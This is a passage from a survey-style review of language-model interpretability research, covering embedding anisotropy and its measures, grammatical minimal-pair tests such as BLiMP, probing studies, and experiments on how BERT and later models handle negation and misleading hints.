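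This argument has a weak step, because the alignment of the average query with the average key cannot by itself sharpen attention. Adding a constant to all the scores does not change the softmax output, so a shift common to all the keys leaves a word's attention weights unchanged. A shift common to all the queries does have an effect, because it pushes every word's attention toward the same keys. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they show correlations and do not prove that sharp attention requires anisotropy. Neither their account nor the one about rare words explains why the effect is concentrated in a few dimensions.

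### What counts as isotropic

The cone may also be a poor description of the space as a whole. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, found isolated clusters and argued that the vectors are isotropic within them. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy*, grouped the vectors into clusters and subtracted each cluster's mean. This made the vectors of BERT and RoBERTa almost isotropic, but those of GPT-2 remained far from it, which contradicts Cai and colleagues. Rajaee and Pilehvar thought the use of cosine similarity might explain the disagreement.

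Average cosine has a basic fault as a measure of isotropy. In statistics, isotropy means that the variance is the same in every direction, wherever the centre is, but average cosine mostly detects whether the vectors are centred on the origin. If half of all vectors are (1, 0) and the other half are (−1, 0), their average cosine is 0, although they all lie on one line. A perfectly round cloud of points centred on (10, 10) can have an average cosine close to 1.

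Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, proposed a measure based on this definition. If λᵢ is the variance along the *i*-th principal component and *d* is the number of dimensions, their formula simplifies to

IsoScore = (k − 1) / (d − 1), where k = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

*k* is effectively the number of dimensions in use. If the variance is the same in every dimension, *k* equals *d* and the score is 1. If all the variance is in one dimension, *k* equals 1 and the score is 0. BERT, DistilBERT, GPT and GPT-2 all scored below 0.18, so they are anisotropic by this definition too. But the scores did not fall significantly from the lower layers to the upper ones, although average cosine had suggested they would.

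### Is anisotropy harmful?

Gao and colleagues thought the cone limits what a model can express. They added the average cosine between word vectors to the training loss, and translation scores between English and German improved by about one BLEU point in each direction. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that this penalty is not enough to prevent the problem. Correcting the vectors after training, for example by standardising them, also often helps with tasks that compare vectors directly.

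Rudman and Eickhoff argued in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) that the field had drawn the wrong conclusion from such results. When they fine-tuned BERT with a penalty on average cosine, the vectors' mean moved, but their IsoScore was still only 0.004, equivalent to about four of 768 dimensions. They therefore built a penalty from a version of IsoScore, which let them raise or lower isotropy during fine-tuning. Raising it tended to hurt performance, while lowering it improved BERT's results on eight of nine tasks, by 0.02 to 0.74 points.

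These gains are small, many are within the variation between training runs, and the method had extra settings to tune. As Rudman and Eickhoff acknowledge, the experiments also cover only fine-tuning, so they do not show how a model trained to be isotropic from the start would behave. The experiments support the claim that isotropy is unnecessary more strongly than the claim that anisotropy is beneficial.

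Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, offered a way to reconcile the results. A linear classifier works best when the vectors for each class form a separate cluster, but strict isotropy rules out clusters. Spreading the vectors evenly can therefore help rank pairs by similarity but make it harder to sort items into classes. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) supports this view, finding that when recent models use a prompt to produce a vector for a whole text, the isotropy of the vectors varies with the task. Training for better vectors does not always reduce anisotropy. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), a Llama model with attention in both directions became most anisotropic after training on labelled pairs of texts, and least anisotropic after similar training without labels.

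Researchers still disagree about how to measure anisotropy. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports both average cosine and IsoScore. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports average cosine and the length of the mean vector divided by the mean length of the vectors. The second measure adds little, since for vectors of equal length the average cosine is the square of that ratio. Sometimes the choice of measure matters less. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) found multilingual models less isotropic than comparable monolingual ones on all three measures it used.

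A poorly chosen measure can produce a false discovery. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tested ways of measuring whether 21 models represent different languages in a shared form. One method keeps only the directions with the most variance, then checks how often a word looks as if it belongs to another language. In every model that seemed to share the most, the method had kept just two directions, out of as many as 5,120. Probes could still recover which language a word came from using the discarded directions.

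## Tests of grammar that compare the probabilities of sentences

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is nearer. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor. It stands between the subject and the verb, differs from the subject in number, and can lead people to write "is" by mistake. To test a language model, an experimenter gives it "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is".

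### From recurrent networks to BERT

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, built about 1.35 million such problems from Wikipedia. An LSTM is a recurrent network, an older design that processes a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary of it. One trained specifically to predict whether the next verb was singular or plural was wrong only 0.83 per cent of the time. A version given only the common nouns was wrong 4.2 per cent of the time, so most sentences are easy. When four attractors separated subject and verb, the full network's error rate rose to 17.6 per cent, while that of the noun-only versions rose as high as 84 per cent.

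An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did much worse, falling below chance on the hardest sentences. Even a very large language model from Google chose the wrong verb in 28.5 per cent of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that a network does not learn agreement from word prediction alone.

Two years later, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) overturned that conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They tuned their LSTM more carefully, and it performed nearly as well as the specially trained network on the same test sentences. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model could choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't, so they also replaced the content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states"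 became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds".

In Italian, the LSTM scored 92.1 per cent on real sentences and 85.5 on nonsense, compared with 94.5 and 88.4 for native speakers. It scored lower in English, at 81.0 and 74.1, though the English test had only 41 original sentences. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports the objection that the networks might use a shallow rule, such as giving every verb the number of the first noun. "The keys to the cabinet are" would not expose that rule.

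BERT needed a different procedure because it uses the words on both sides. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, gave it the whole sentence with the verb masked, as in "the game that the guard hates ___ bad", and counted a success if

p("is" | rest of the sentence) > p("are" | rest of the sentence)

He expected BERT to fail, because attention gets information about word order only from the position vectors. The table gives the percentages of correct choices, with any earlier results for LSTMs and people.

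| Test | BERT-base | BERT-large | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, one attractor | 97 | 97 | | |
| Wikipedia, four attractors | 97 | 96 | | |
| Nonsense sentences | 83 | 80 | 74 | |
| Verb after a relative clause ("the game that the guard hates is") | 89 | 85 | 50 | 85 |
| Verb inside the relative clause ("hates") | 95 | 99 | 84 | 78 |
| Verb in a reported clause ("the guard said the game is") | 83 | 86 | 99 | 93 |

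The scores inside the relative clause are good evidence against the first-noun rule, which fails there whenever the two nouns differ in number. The comparison with LSTMs is less well controlled, because BERT had more training text and saw the words after the verb, which can reveal the verb's number. Goldberg removed the Wikipedia sentences with "is" and "are" for this reason, but a later "their" could still help with other verbs. *Does BERT agree?* (Bacon and Regier, 2019) extended the test to 26 languages and four kinds of agreement. BERT was right in 94.3 per cent of cases overall, though it scored much lower in a handful of languages.

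### Particular words and shuffled text

Of the 383 nonsense sentences in the test, 311 contained no attractor, so BERT's score on them is limited evidence that it learned an abstract rule. On the 63 sentences with exactly one attractor, BERT-large scored 75 per cent. *Does BERT really agree?* (2022) varied the construction and the meaningfulness of the sentences separately, and found that when an attractor was present, BERT's success depended on the particular words.

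In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei and colleagues (2021) pretrained several BERT models to isolate the effect of verb-form frequency. Suppose the training text contains "combat" far more often than "combats". A model may correctly identify a subject as singular and still prefer "combat" because that form is so much more common. Consistent with this, BERT seemed to apply the agreement rule in general, but it had trouble learning which forms were singular and which were plural, and overcoming strong preferences acquired in training.

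In 2021 Koustuv Sinha and colleagues pretrained versions of RoBERTa on sentences with the words in random order, then fine-tuned them on normal text. The models still did well on many tests of language understanding, and surprisingly well on some syntactic probes. The group concluded that pretraining helps mainly by teaching a model which words occur together.

Mostafa Abdou and colleagues replied in 2022 with *Word Order Does Matter and Shuffled Language Models Know It*. The text had been shuffled before the tokeniser split rarer words into fragments, so the fragments of each word stayed together in their original order. Models trained without this flaw still retained a little information about order, because sentence length and word frequency are statistically related. Abdou's group also found tasks outside GLUE that require knowledge of word order, often more than fine-tuning could teach.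 The original finding therefore seems to reflect the design of GLUE and the probes as much as what BERT learns from normal text.

### BLiMP

Agreement is only one part of grammar. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) covers 12 areas of English grammar with 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each. Linguists wrote a template for each set, and software filled it with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000.

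The pairs call for a score for the whole sentence. A left-to-right model provides one directly, as the sum of the log probabilities of each word given the words before it:

log P(S) = Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

BERT has no such sum, so researchers usually mask one token at a time and compute a pseudo-log-likelihood:

PLL(S) = Σₜ log p(wₜ | all the other words of S)

To score "a dog bites the man", the experimenter runs BERT five times, hiding a different word each time, and adds up the log probabilities it assigns to the hidden words. The total can rank two sentences, although it is not the logarithm of a true probability, because BERT predicts each word from all the others. A model's accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the acceptable sentence has the higher score, and chance is 50%.

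| Area | Acceptable | Unacceptable | GPT-2 | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Negative polarity | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 78.9 | 88.1 |
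| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| All 12 areas | | | 81.5 | 88.6 |

Negative polarity items are words such as "ever" that normally need a negative or similar setting, and islands are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot leave. An LSTM scored 46.6 per cent on islands, which is near chance. The last column shows how often individual crowd workers agreed with the labels. The majority vote of 20 workers matched the labels 96.4 per cent of the time, so a model that beats "human performance" on BLiMP may still score well below the majority vote.

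The templates sometimes produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues replied that both members of a pair are equally odd, so the difference in probability still reflects the grammar. That answers the objection about odd meanings, but *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) raises a separate one, that the sentences have little structural variety. This matters because a thousand pairs from one template are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent examples.

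### A review of 337 studies

Warstadt and colleagues did not test BERT, but many others have since tested it and its relatives. Graichen and colleagues searched Google Scholar and the references of six earlier reviews, and from 636 candidates they kept 337 articles that appeared by the end of July 2025. Of the 3,074 results they recorded, 30 per cent are for BERT and 58 per cent are for BERT and its variants together. English is the only language in 69 per cent of the articles.

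On BLiMP, the median score was above 85 per cent for every kind of agreement. It was below 75 per cent for negative polarity, quantifiers, islands, binding (the rules for pronouns such as "himself"), and two areas that depend on what each verb allows around it. The best scores matched or beat those of individual people in seven of eleven areas. Models that did well in one area tended to do well in the others, and models that use context on both sides tended to beat left-to-right ones. Graichen and colleagues concluded that transformers are good at formal syntax and weaker where syntax meets meaning.

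Their wider data, 1,557 accuracy scores from 76 studies in 113 languages, supports this less clearly. In a regression, agreement and parts of speech scored above average, while negation and argument structure scored below. But hierarchical structure, one of the most formal topics in syntax, was also below average. Graichen and colleagues suspect that this category mixes very different tests. In addition, 77 per cent of the scores for agreement came from a single study. The effect of the language was clearer, with accuracy rising by about seven points for each step up a scale of digital resources.

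Results from probes varied much less. Of the 147 studies that used them, 85 per cent reported recovering syntactic information, and the rate did not differ substantially between areas of grammar that models handle well and areas they handle badly. Publication bias may explain some of this success. Another possible reason is that the vectors keep all of a sentence's grammatical information, as Pimentel and colleagues proved, so a capable probe should find some of it nearly every time. Graichen and colleagues took the mismatch between probe results and model performance as further evidence that a successful probe is not a reliable sign of knowledge the model can use. Only 19 per cent of the work they reviewed used interventions, which directly test whether the model can use what a probe finds.

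### Do better trees go with better grammar?

The review compares separate studies of different models. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Ananth Agarwal and colleagues at Stanford, including Christopher Manning, co-inventor of the structural probe, collected both kinds of evidence from the same models. They tested 32 models of up to eight billion parameters, including RoBERTa but not BERT.

For each model, they trained three probes on the Penn Treebank: the structural probe, a variant of it that may only rotate and rescale the vectors, and a probe that picks out the word each word depends on. They applied the probes to BLiMP's acceptable sentences and fitted a line across the 32 models:

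BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · probe score

If models with more recoverable trees were better at grammar, β₁ would be clearly positive.

| Probe | β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural probe | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotate-and-rescale variant | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word probe | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if there were no relationship. R² is the share of the variation between models that the probe score explains, which here is at most 5 per cent. For subject–verb agreement, where a syntax tree should be most useful, all three slopes were slightly negative, but none was significant.

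When Agarwal and colleagues divided BLiMP into 13 areas, only reflexive agreement gave a significant correlation, and only with the first two probes. They had also trained a control probe to reproduce the distances between GloVe vectors for pairs of words with the same part of speech, so that it would have nothing to do with syntax. This probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms such as "broken", so a single correlation for reflexives doesn't mean much.

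Perhaps most of a syntax tree is irrelevant to any particular pair of sentences. To choose between "aggravate" and "aggravates" in "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", a model needs to connect the verb with "prints" and can ignore the other links. Agarwal and colleagues therefore checked that one link in four difficult sets. In three of them, most models found the link but chose the wrong sentence, or the reverse, in 40 to 60 per cent of cases, roughly what chance would produce.

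They concluded that probe accuracy does not predict grammatical behaviour at all. This is a little too strong, because a study of 32 models could miss a modest relationship. The result may also reflect a flaw in the probes. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the structural probe often links a verb to the nearest noun, so a model might represent the right link in a form that the probe misses.

Still, the clash makes it hard to treat a UUAS of 80 as a measure of how much grammar a model has learned. A model may not need one annotation scheme's trees to predict words, and it may assign the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a BLiMP pair only because that sentence contains more common word sequences.

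### Grammaticality in the hidden vectors

Probability is also an awkward measure of grammar, because an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one. People are probably more likely to write "The key to the cabinets are on the table", a common kind of mistake, than a correct sentence about a key too rusty for its keyhole. Minimal pairs reduce this problem by keeping most of the sentence constant, but they don't show whether a model distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in general. Two studies from 2026 looked for that distinction in the vectors of left-to-right models.

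Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a linear probe on the last token's vector to tell the originals from the copies. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored the acceptable sentence higher in about 84 per cent of BLiMP pairs, compared with 78 per cent for sentence probability. The difference was larger when an acceptable and an unacceptable sentence were picked at random instead of in matched pairs. The acceptable one then scored higher 76 per cent of the time with the probe and about 60 per cent of the time with probability.

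This transfer to finer errors is impressive because the damage in the training data was crude. The probe was worse than probability at detecting implausible sentences, such as one in which an actor wins a battle instead of an award. This is the result one would hope for if the probe responds to grammar. Even on grammar, though, the probe was not always better, since probability was more accurate on BLiMP's ellipsis pairs in all six models.

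Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged the vectors of grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and took the difference:

θ = mean(grammatical) − mean(ungrammatical)

They centred the vectors and classified a sentence with vector *x* as grammatical if θ · x > 0. They fitted θ to examples from linguistics articles and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP. They counted a BLiMP set as a success if accuracy was significantly higher than with shuffled labels and the difference was at least five points. The success rate ranged from 13 per cent for the smallest model, which had 14 million parameters, to 94 per cent for Qwen3-14B.

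To check that the probe was not just detecting probability, they fitted it to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that detected only probability would then give the wrong answers, but average accuracy fell by no more than 3.2 points in any model. Probes found almost no sign of an error at the word just before it, where the sentence could still have continued correctly. A direction fitted to one area of grammar often worked in others, and in the Llama models a direction fitted to English worked nearly as well in other languages as directions fitted to those languages.

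Even the successful probes were only modestly accurate, averaging 66.6 per cent in English across the five strongest models, where chance was 50. Li and Kim deliberately chose a weak probe and used only the last layer, so the vectors may well contain more information than the probe found. On some BLiMP sets the probe was more accurate than a comparison of sentence probabilities in nearly every model, and on others it was consistently less accurate. Evidently the vectors contain some distinctions that have little effect on the model's predictions, and the predictions reflect others that this probe cannot detect.

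## Tests borrowed from psycholinguistics: negation, roles and inference

"A robin is not a bird" is false but grammatical, so a grammar test like BLiMP can't detect when a model gives it a higher probability than "A robin is not a tree". To test whether BERT's predictions reflect what sentences mean, Ettinger (2020), in *What BERT Is Not*, took sentences from experiments on people, removed the last word, and examined which words BERT predicted in its place.

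### What people expect, with and without time to think

People usually take a cloze test, the fill-in-the-blank exercise that also serves to train BERT, without any time pressure. The cloze probability of a word *w* in a context *c* is the share of people who choose it:

cloze(w | c) = people who complete c with w / people asked

The N400 is a brain response that scalp electrodes detect about 400 milliseconds after a person encounters a word. It is stronger for words that fit the context badly, so it reflects what the person expected before having time to think. The two measures usually agree.

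Ettinger chose three experiments in which some piece of information, such as the word "not", clearly matters to people who have time to think but has little effect on the N400. A model that relies on loose associations between words should do badly on the same sentences. She used the brain data to find difficult items, not to test whether BERT processes language as people do, and she judged BERT against the cloze answers or, for negation, against the truth. Her figures are the same in the first version of the study (2019), but she counted the items differently there and so gave two of the test sets different names.

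### Inference and roles

The inference test has 34 two-sentence passages. In one, a man can't get a red mark off his face after a kiss, and the passage ends "He finally just asked her to stop wearing that ___". People say "lipstick". The expected words had an average cloze probability of .74, compared with .004 for related words such as "mascara". Yet the N400 suggested that people had partly expected the related words too.

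BERT-large included the expected word in its top five for 52.9 per cent of the passages. When it failed, its answers often fitted the second sentence but not the first. In one passage, a man needs to cut wood for shelves and asks to borrow something from his neighbour, and the model predicted "car", "house", "room", "truck" and "apartment". Shuffling the words of the first sentence reduced the top-five score to 39.2 per cent, so word order mattered. But many of the passages it still got right contained a word such as "touchdown", which suggests "football" in any order.

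The test of roles uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the order of two nouns. In one sentence, a restaurant owner can't remember "which customer the waitress had served". Its partner swaps "customer" and "waitress", so the customer does the serving and the verb no longer fits. The N400 brain response to the verb was about the same in both, although people's cloze answers differed clearly. BERT-large gave the verb a higher probability in the original sentence than in the reversed one in 86.4 per cent of pairs, but the difference exceeded .01 in only 43.2 per cent.

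| Test | What counts as success | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | "lipstick" beats "mascara" and "bracelet" | 73.5 | 79.4 |
| Inference | the same, by more than .01 | 44.1 | 58.8 |
| Roles | "served" is likelier with the waitress serving | 75.0 | 86.4 |
| Roles | the same, by more than .01 | 31.8 | 43.2 |
| Affirmative | "A robin is a": "bird" beats "tree" | 100 | 100 |
| Negated | "A robin is not a": "tree" beats "bird" | 0 | 0 |

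Ettinger considered .01 a generous threshold, because the average difference in cloze probability between the two orders was .233. But a verb with a probability of .009 in one order and .0001 in the other would fail it, even though the verb is ninety times more likely in the right order. Many verbs could complete these sentences, so even good ones may have low probabilities. The 43.2 per cent is therefore better evidence that BERT's predictions were vague than that it was insensitive to who did what to whom. Ettinger likewise blamed weak knowledge of events more than insensitivity to word order. For "which bear the girl had ___", BERT-base predicted "killed" and "bitten", much as it did when the bear was the attacker. BERT-large did not predict those verbs, but it did predict "entered", which makes little sense.

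### Robins and smokers

The negation results were the most striking. BERT-large's top prediction for "A robin is a ___" was "bird", and its top two for "A robin is not a ___" were "robin" and "bird". For all 18 negated sentences, both sizes of BERT gave a higher probability to the category that made the sentence false than to the one that made it true. People's N400 responses show the same pattern on these sentences, but people also know that sentences such as "A robin is not a bird" are false.

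Ettinger added sentences from a later experiment that contrasted natural statements with less natural ones. The natural statement "Most smokers find that quitting is very ___" should end in "difficult", or in "easy" if "isn't" replaces "is". On natural negated sentences, BERT-base preferred the true ending 87.5 per cent of the time and BERT-large 100 per cent. On less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very ___", both scored zero again.

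Each of these percentages is based on only eight sentences. Ettinger suspected that BERT did well on the natural sentences because similar statements are common in its training text, not because it understood negation. Even among the natural sentences, BERT's top five endings for "quitting isn't very" included both "easy" and "difficult".

### Negated facts and misleading hints

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) reported a similar result from a much larger experiment. They inserted words such as "not" into LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank queries about facts, to make 42,867 negated sentences. BERT-large's first choice was "fly" for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___". In general, adding "not" changed BERT's ranking of the vocabulary less than changing the person in the query did, for example from Einstein to Newton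 in a query about a birthplace.

Their conclusion that such models do not distinguish negated from ordinary queries is too strong for BERT-large. In the two largest groups of queries, which cover about 33,000 facts, its first choice stayed the same after negation in 45 and 54 per cent of cases on average, so it changed about half the time. Some of the changes were sensible, such as the switch from Toyota to Ferrari when the query was who does not own Lexus.

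Kassner and Schütze also tried misleading hints, which they called misprimes. They put a wrong answer and a question mark in front of queries that BERT-large had answered correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", for example, it answered "talk". In the largest group of facts, BERT-large lost 22.1 per cent of its correct answers when the hints were random words and 59.9 per cent when they were words it had ranked highly as answers. With twenty neutral sentences between the highly ranked hint and the query, it still lost 41.2 per cent. For people's birthplaces, it lost 99.5 per cent of its correct answers when given highly ranked hints.

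Kassner and Schütze argued that BERT was matching its input against similar text more than recalling facts. This is plausible, though the hints are an unusual kind of text. A writer who begins with "Kiev?" may well mention Kiev again, so it makes some sense for a model trained to predict text to give that word a higher probability.

BERT may handle negation badly because negated sentences are rare in its training text. To test this, researchers trained a BERT-base from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of sentences such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". For some subjects they left out either all the affirmative or all the negated sentences, then tested whether the model could predict the missing ones. It was about 90 per cent accurate on sentences it had seen and 20 per cent on the missing ones. But after it was fine-tuned to classify sentences as true or false, it classified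 every unseen sentence correctly.

Kassner and Schütze concluded that BERT can learn negation from labelled examples but not easily from predicting words. The evidence is less clear, because BERT did just as badly on affirmative sentences missing from its training data. Subjects came in groups that shared the same adjectives, so in principle it could have predicted these sentences from patterns within each group, without understanding "not". It may have had trouble generalising from such a small language.

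Extra training helps BERT somewhat. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) trained it to judge whether one sentence could follow another. After "The computer screen stayed blank", for instance, it had to accept "It didn't display any images" and reject "It displayed some images". On CondaQA, a set of questions about passages containing negation, BERT-large's accuracy rose from 48.5 to 51.9 per cent. The share of questions it answered correctly for both a passage and all three edited versions rose from 3.6 to 11.1 per cent, which is still very low.

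### Does the blank have a right answer?

Ettinger acknowledged that almost anything can follow "A robin is not a", so she compared two given words instead of counting correct answers. *Context Matters* (Gubelmann and Handschuh, 2022) took the problem further with the example "Birds cannot fly". People do say this, perhaps about ostriches, in a multiple-choice question, or as a sarcastic reply to an absurd claim. They have much less reason to state the truth that birds cannot breastfeed. A model that predicts "fly" after "Birds cannot" may therefore be right about what people write, and its prediction shows little about whether it understands "cannot". The same applies to the robin, since hardly anyone needs to deny that a robin is a tree.

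Gubelmann and Handschuh therefore supplied a context that determines which answer is wrong. They first had each model complete a sentence such as "Jessica is a printer and she likes to ___". If its top prediction was "draw", they added the statement that Jessica "doesn't like to draw" and had the model complete "However, she does like to ___". Repeating "draw" is then an error, however probable the verb was at first. In the affirmative version, Jessica tries to draw as often as possible, so repeating the verb is fine.

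All but two of the models they tested were clearly sensitive to negation. The best, a RoBERTa-large that they had trained further on 315,000 Wikipedia sentences, repeated the verb about 8 per cent of the time after a negated sentence and 52 per cent after an affirmative one. BERT-large, with the same extra training, still repeated a negated verb in almost 40 per cent of cases when the verb was its top prediction, but in only about 2 per cent when the verb was a lower-ranked prediction. Evidently, its associations could still outweigh the negation.

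Gubelmann and Handschuh thought it justified to say that their best model understands negation, although its error rate rose to about 30 per cent when they inserted an irrelevant remark about the weather between the two sentences. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) also supplied context but added stricter controls. BERT-large passed the basic test but failed the controls completely, so its apparent sensitivity to negation in the earlier study may have had another cause.

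### Larger test sets

Ettinger's test sets were also very small, as she pointed out. Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, calculated that the set of 18 simple negation pairs had only a 1 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between the two best models. They used GPT-3 to write new sentences and removed the bad ones by hand, leaving 750 pairs each for negation and role reversal. They also built 770 negation pairs from a template.

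The table shows BERT-large's results. For categories and roles, it gives the percentage of sentences for which the expected word was among BERT's top five predictions. The last row gives the percentage of sentence pairs in which adding "not" changed BERT's top prediction.

| | Original set | GPT-3's sentences | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category in affirmative sentences | 100 | 53.8 | 65.1 |
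| Verb in role-reversal sentences | 37.5 | 21.5 | |
| First choice changes with "not" | 33.3 | 40.3 | 53.5 |

The new sentences are also harder to predict, which may explain part of the large drop in accuracy. When people gave a single answer, it matched the expected category only 45.5 per cent of the time on GPT-3's sentences and 58.5 per cent on the template ones. For role reversal, people matched the expected verb 10 per cent of the time, and two people rarely gave the same answer. GPT-3 had the expected verb among its top five predictions for only 24.6 per cent of the role-reversal sentences it had written, which is less surprising if those sentences have no single right ending.

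Shivagunde and colleagues also concluded that BERT is more sensitive to negation than earlier work had suggested, but their measure is much more lenient than Ettinger's. It would count BERT as sensitive if adding "not" to "A robin is a" changed its answer from "bird" to "robin", although both answers make the negated sentence false. The larger sets therefore show that "not" often affects BERT's predictions, which is compatible with Ettinger's finding that BERT did not make the true answer more probable than the false one.

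### From GPT-3 to the models of 2026

Larger models can handle negation worse than smaller ones. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, gave left-to-right models sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ___" and measured how much of the probability of their top predictions fell on known wrong answers, such as "drug". The error was .083 for GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, .172 for GPT-3, with 175 billion, and .195 for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. One likely reason is that a larger model has learned the link between ibuprofen and drugs more firmly.

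InstructGPT did much better at making judgements than at completing sentences. On one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with "not" added to one or both, it scored 76.7 per cent, while GPT-3 scored 52.5, close to chance. With a prompt that mentioned negation, InstructGPT reached 80.7. The contrast resembles Kassner and Schütze's result with fine-tuned BERT, and it suggests that completion tests understate what such models can do with negation after suitable training. But InstructGPT was still below chance on inferences such as whether a man who owns no dog must also own no mammal. Truong and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for newer models, because ChatGPT had done well in a small trial on difficult examples.

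A model's score can depend greatly on the form in which it has to answer. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested whether two small models could identify the part of a sentence that a negation affects, after seeing ten examples. Qwen3-4B was right 76 per cent of the time when it copied out the affected words, 32.6 per cent when it gave only the last of them, and never when it marked each token with a 0 or a 1. A score from a single answer format is therefore a poor measure of whether a model understands what "not" applies to.

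Zhou and colleagues found a way to separate a model's reaction to negation from its final answer. They wrote 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that can fly is a ___" and the same with "cannot", each with one answer that fits the affirmative prompt and one that fits the negated prompt. For any prompt *P*, they compared the scores a model gives the two answers before softmax turns them into probabilities:

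lead(P) = score(answer for the negated prompt) − score(answer for the affirmative prompt)

A model completes a negated prompt correctly if it scores the right word above the wrong one. It is sensitive to negation if that word's lead is greater for the negated prompt than for the affirmative one. Suppose "bird" scores 9 and "dog" scores 3 after "can fly", and they score 7 and 6 after "cannot fly". The lead of "dog" rises from −6 to −1, so the model is sensitive to the negation, but it still scores "bird" higher.

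This happened often. Six open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, were right about only 45.2 to 57.6 per cent of the negated prompts, compared with more than 91 per cent of the affirmative ones. Yet the lead moved in the right direction in 95.1 to 97.8 per cent of the pairs. Ettinger's zero per cent is based only on which word came out ahead, so it doesn't rule out a similar shift in BERT.

Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with the negated concept. They disabled this attention from a chosen layer upwards by letting each token attend only to itself and to the first token, the usual attention sink. Accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64.2 and 68.7 per cent, though these figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best-performing layer for each model. In the two models they examined most closely,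 middle layers seemed to combine a phrase such as "not gas" into a vector that favours "solid" and "liquid" and, less strongly, to suppress "gas" itself.

The problem persists in some commercial models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the first question correctly, it wrongly repeated that answer to the second in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. When the models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

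Models were more likely to repeat their original answer after negation when they had been more confident of it. If they used their knowledge that Madrid is Spain's capital to exclude Madrid, greater confidence should make them less likely to repeat it. In four open models, Yoon and colleagues instead found that negation weakens the original answer and promotes a favoured alternative, such as Paris. Models still repeat the original answer when it has too much support, or when the favoured answer is the one to avoid.

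Gubelmann and Handschuh's objection also partly applies here. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model may treat the "not" as a mistake. By late 2026, neither commercial model was its maker's strongest, so the result may not extend to the best systems.

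## Facts and inferences: knowledge or surface cues?

When BERT completes "The native language of Jean Marais is ___" with "French", it may have learned this fact about the actor from Wikipedia, or it may have guessed because Jean is a typical French name. The same doubt arose about BERT's success at drawing inferences from sentences. In both cases, critics argued that BERT relied on surface cues that happen to accompany the right answers.

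### Facts as fill-in-the-blank queries

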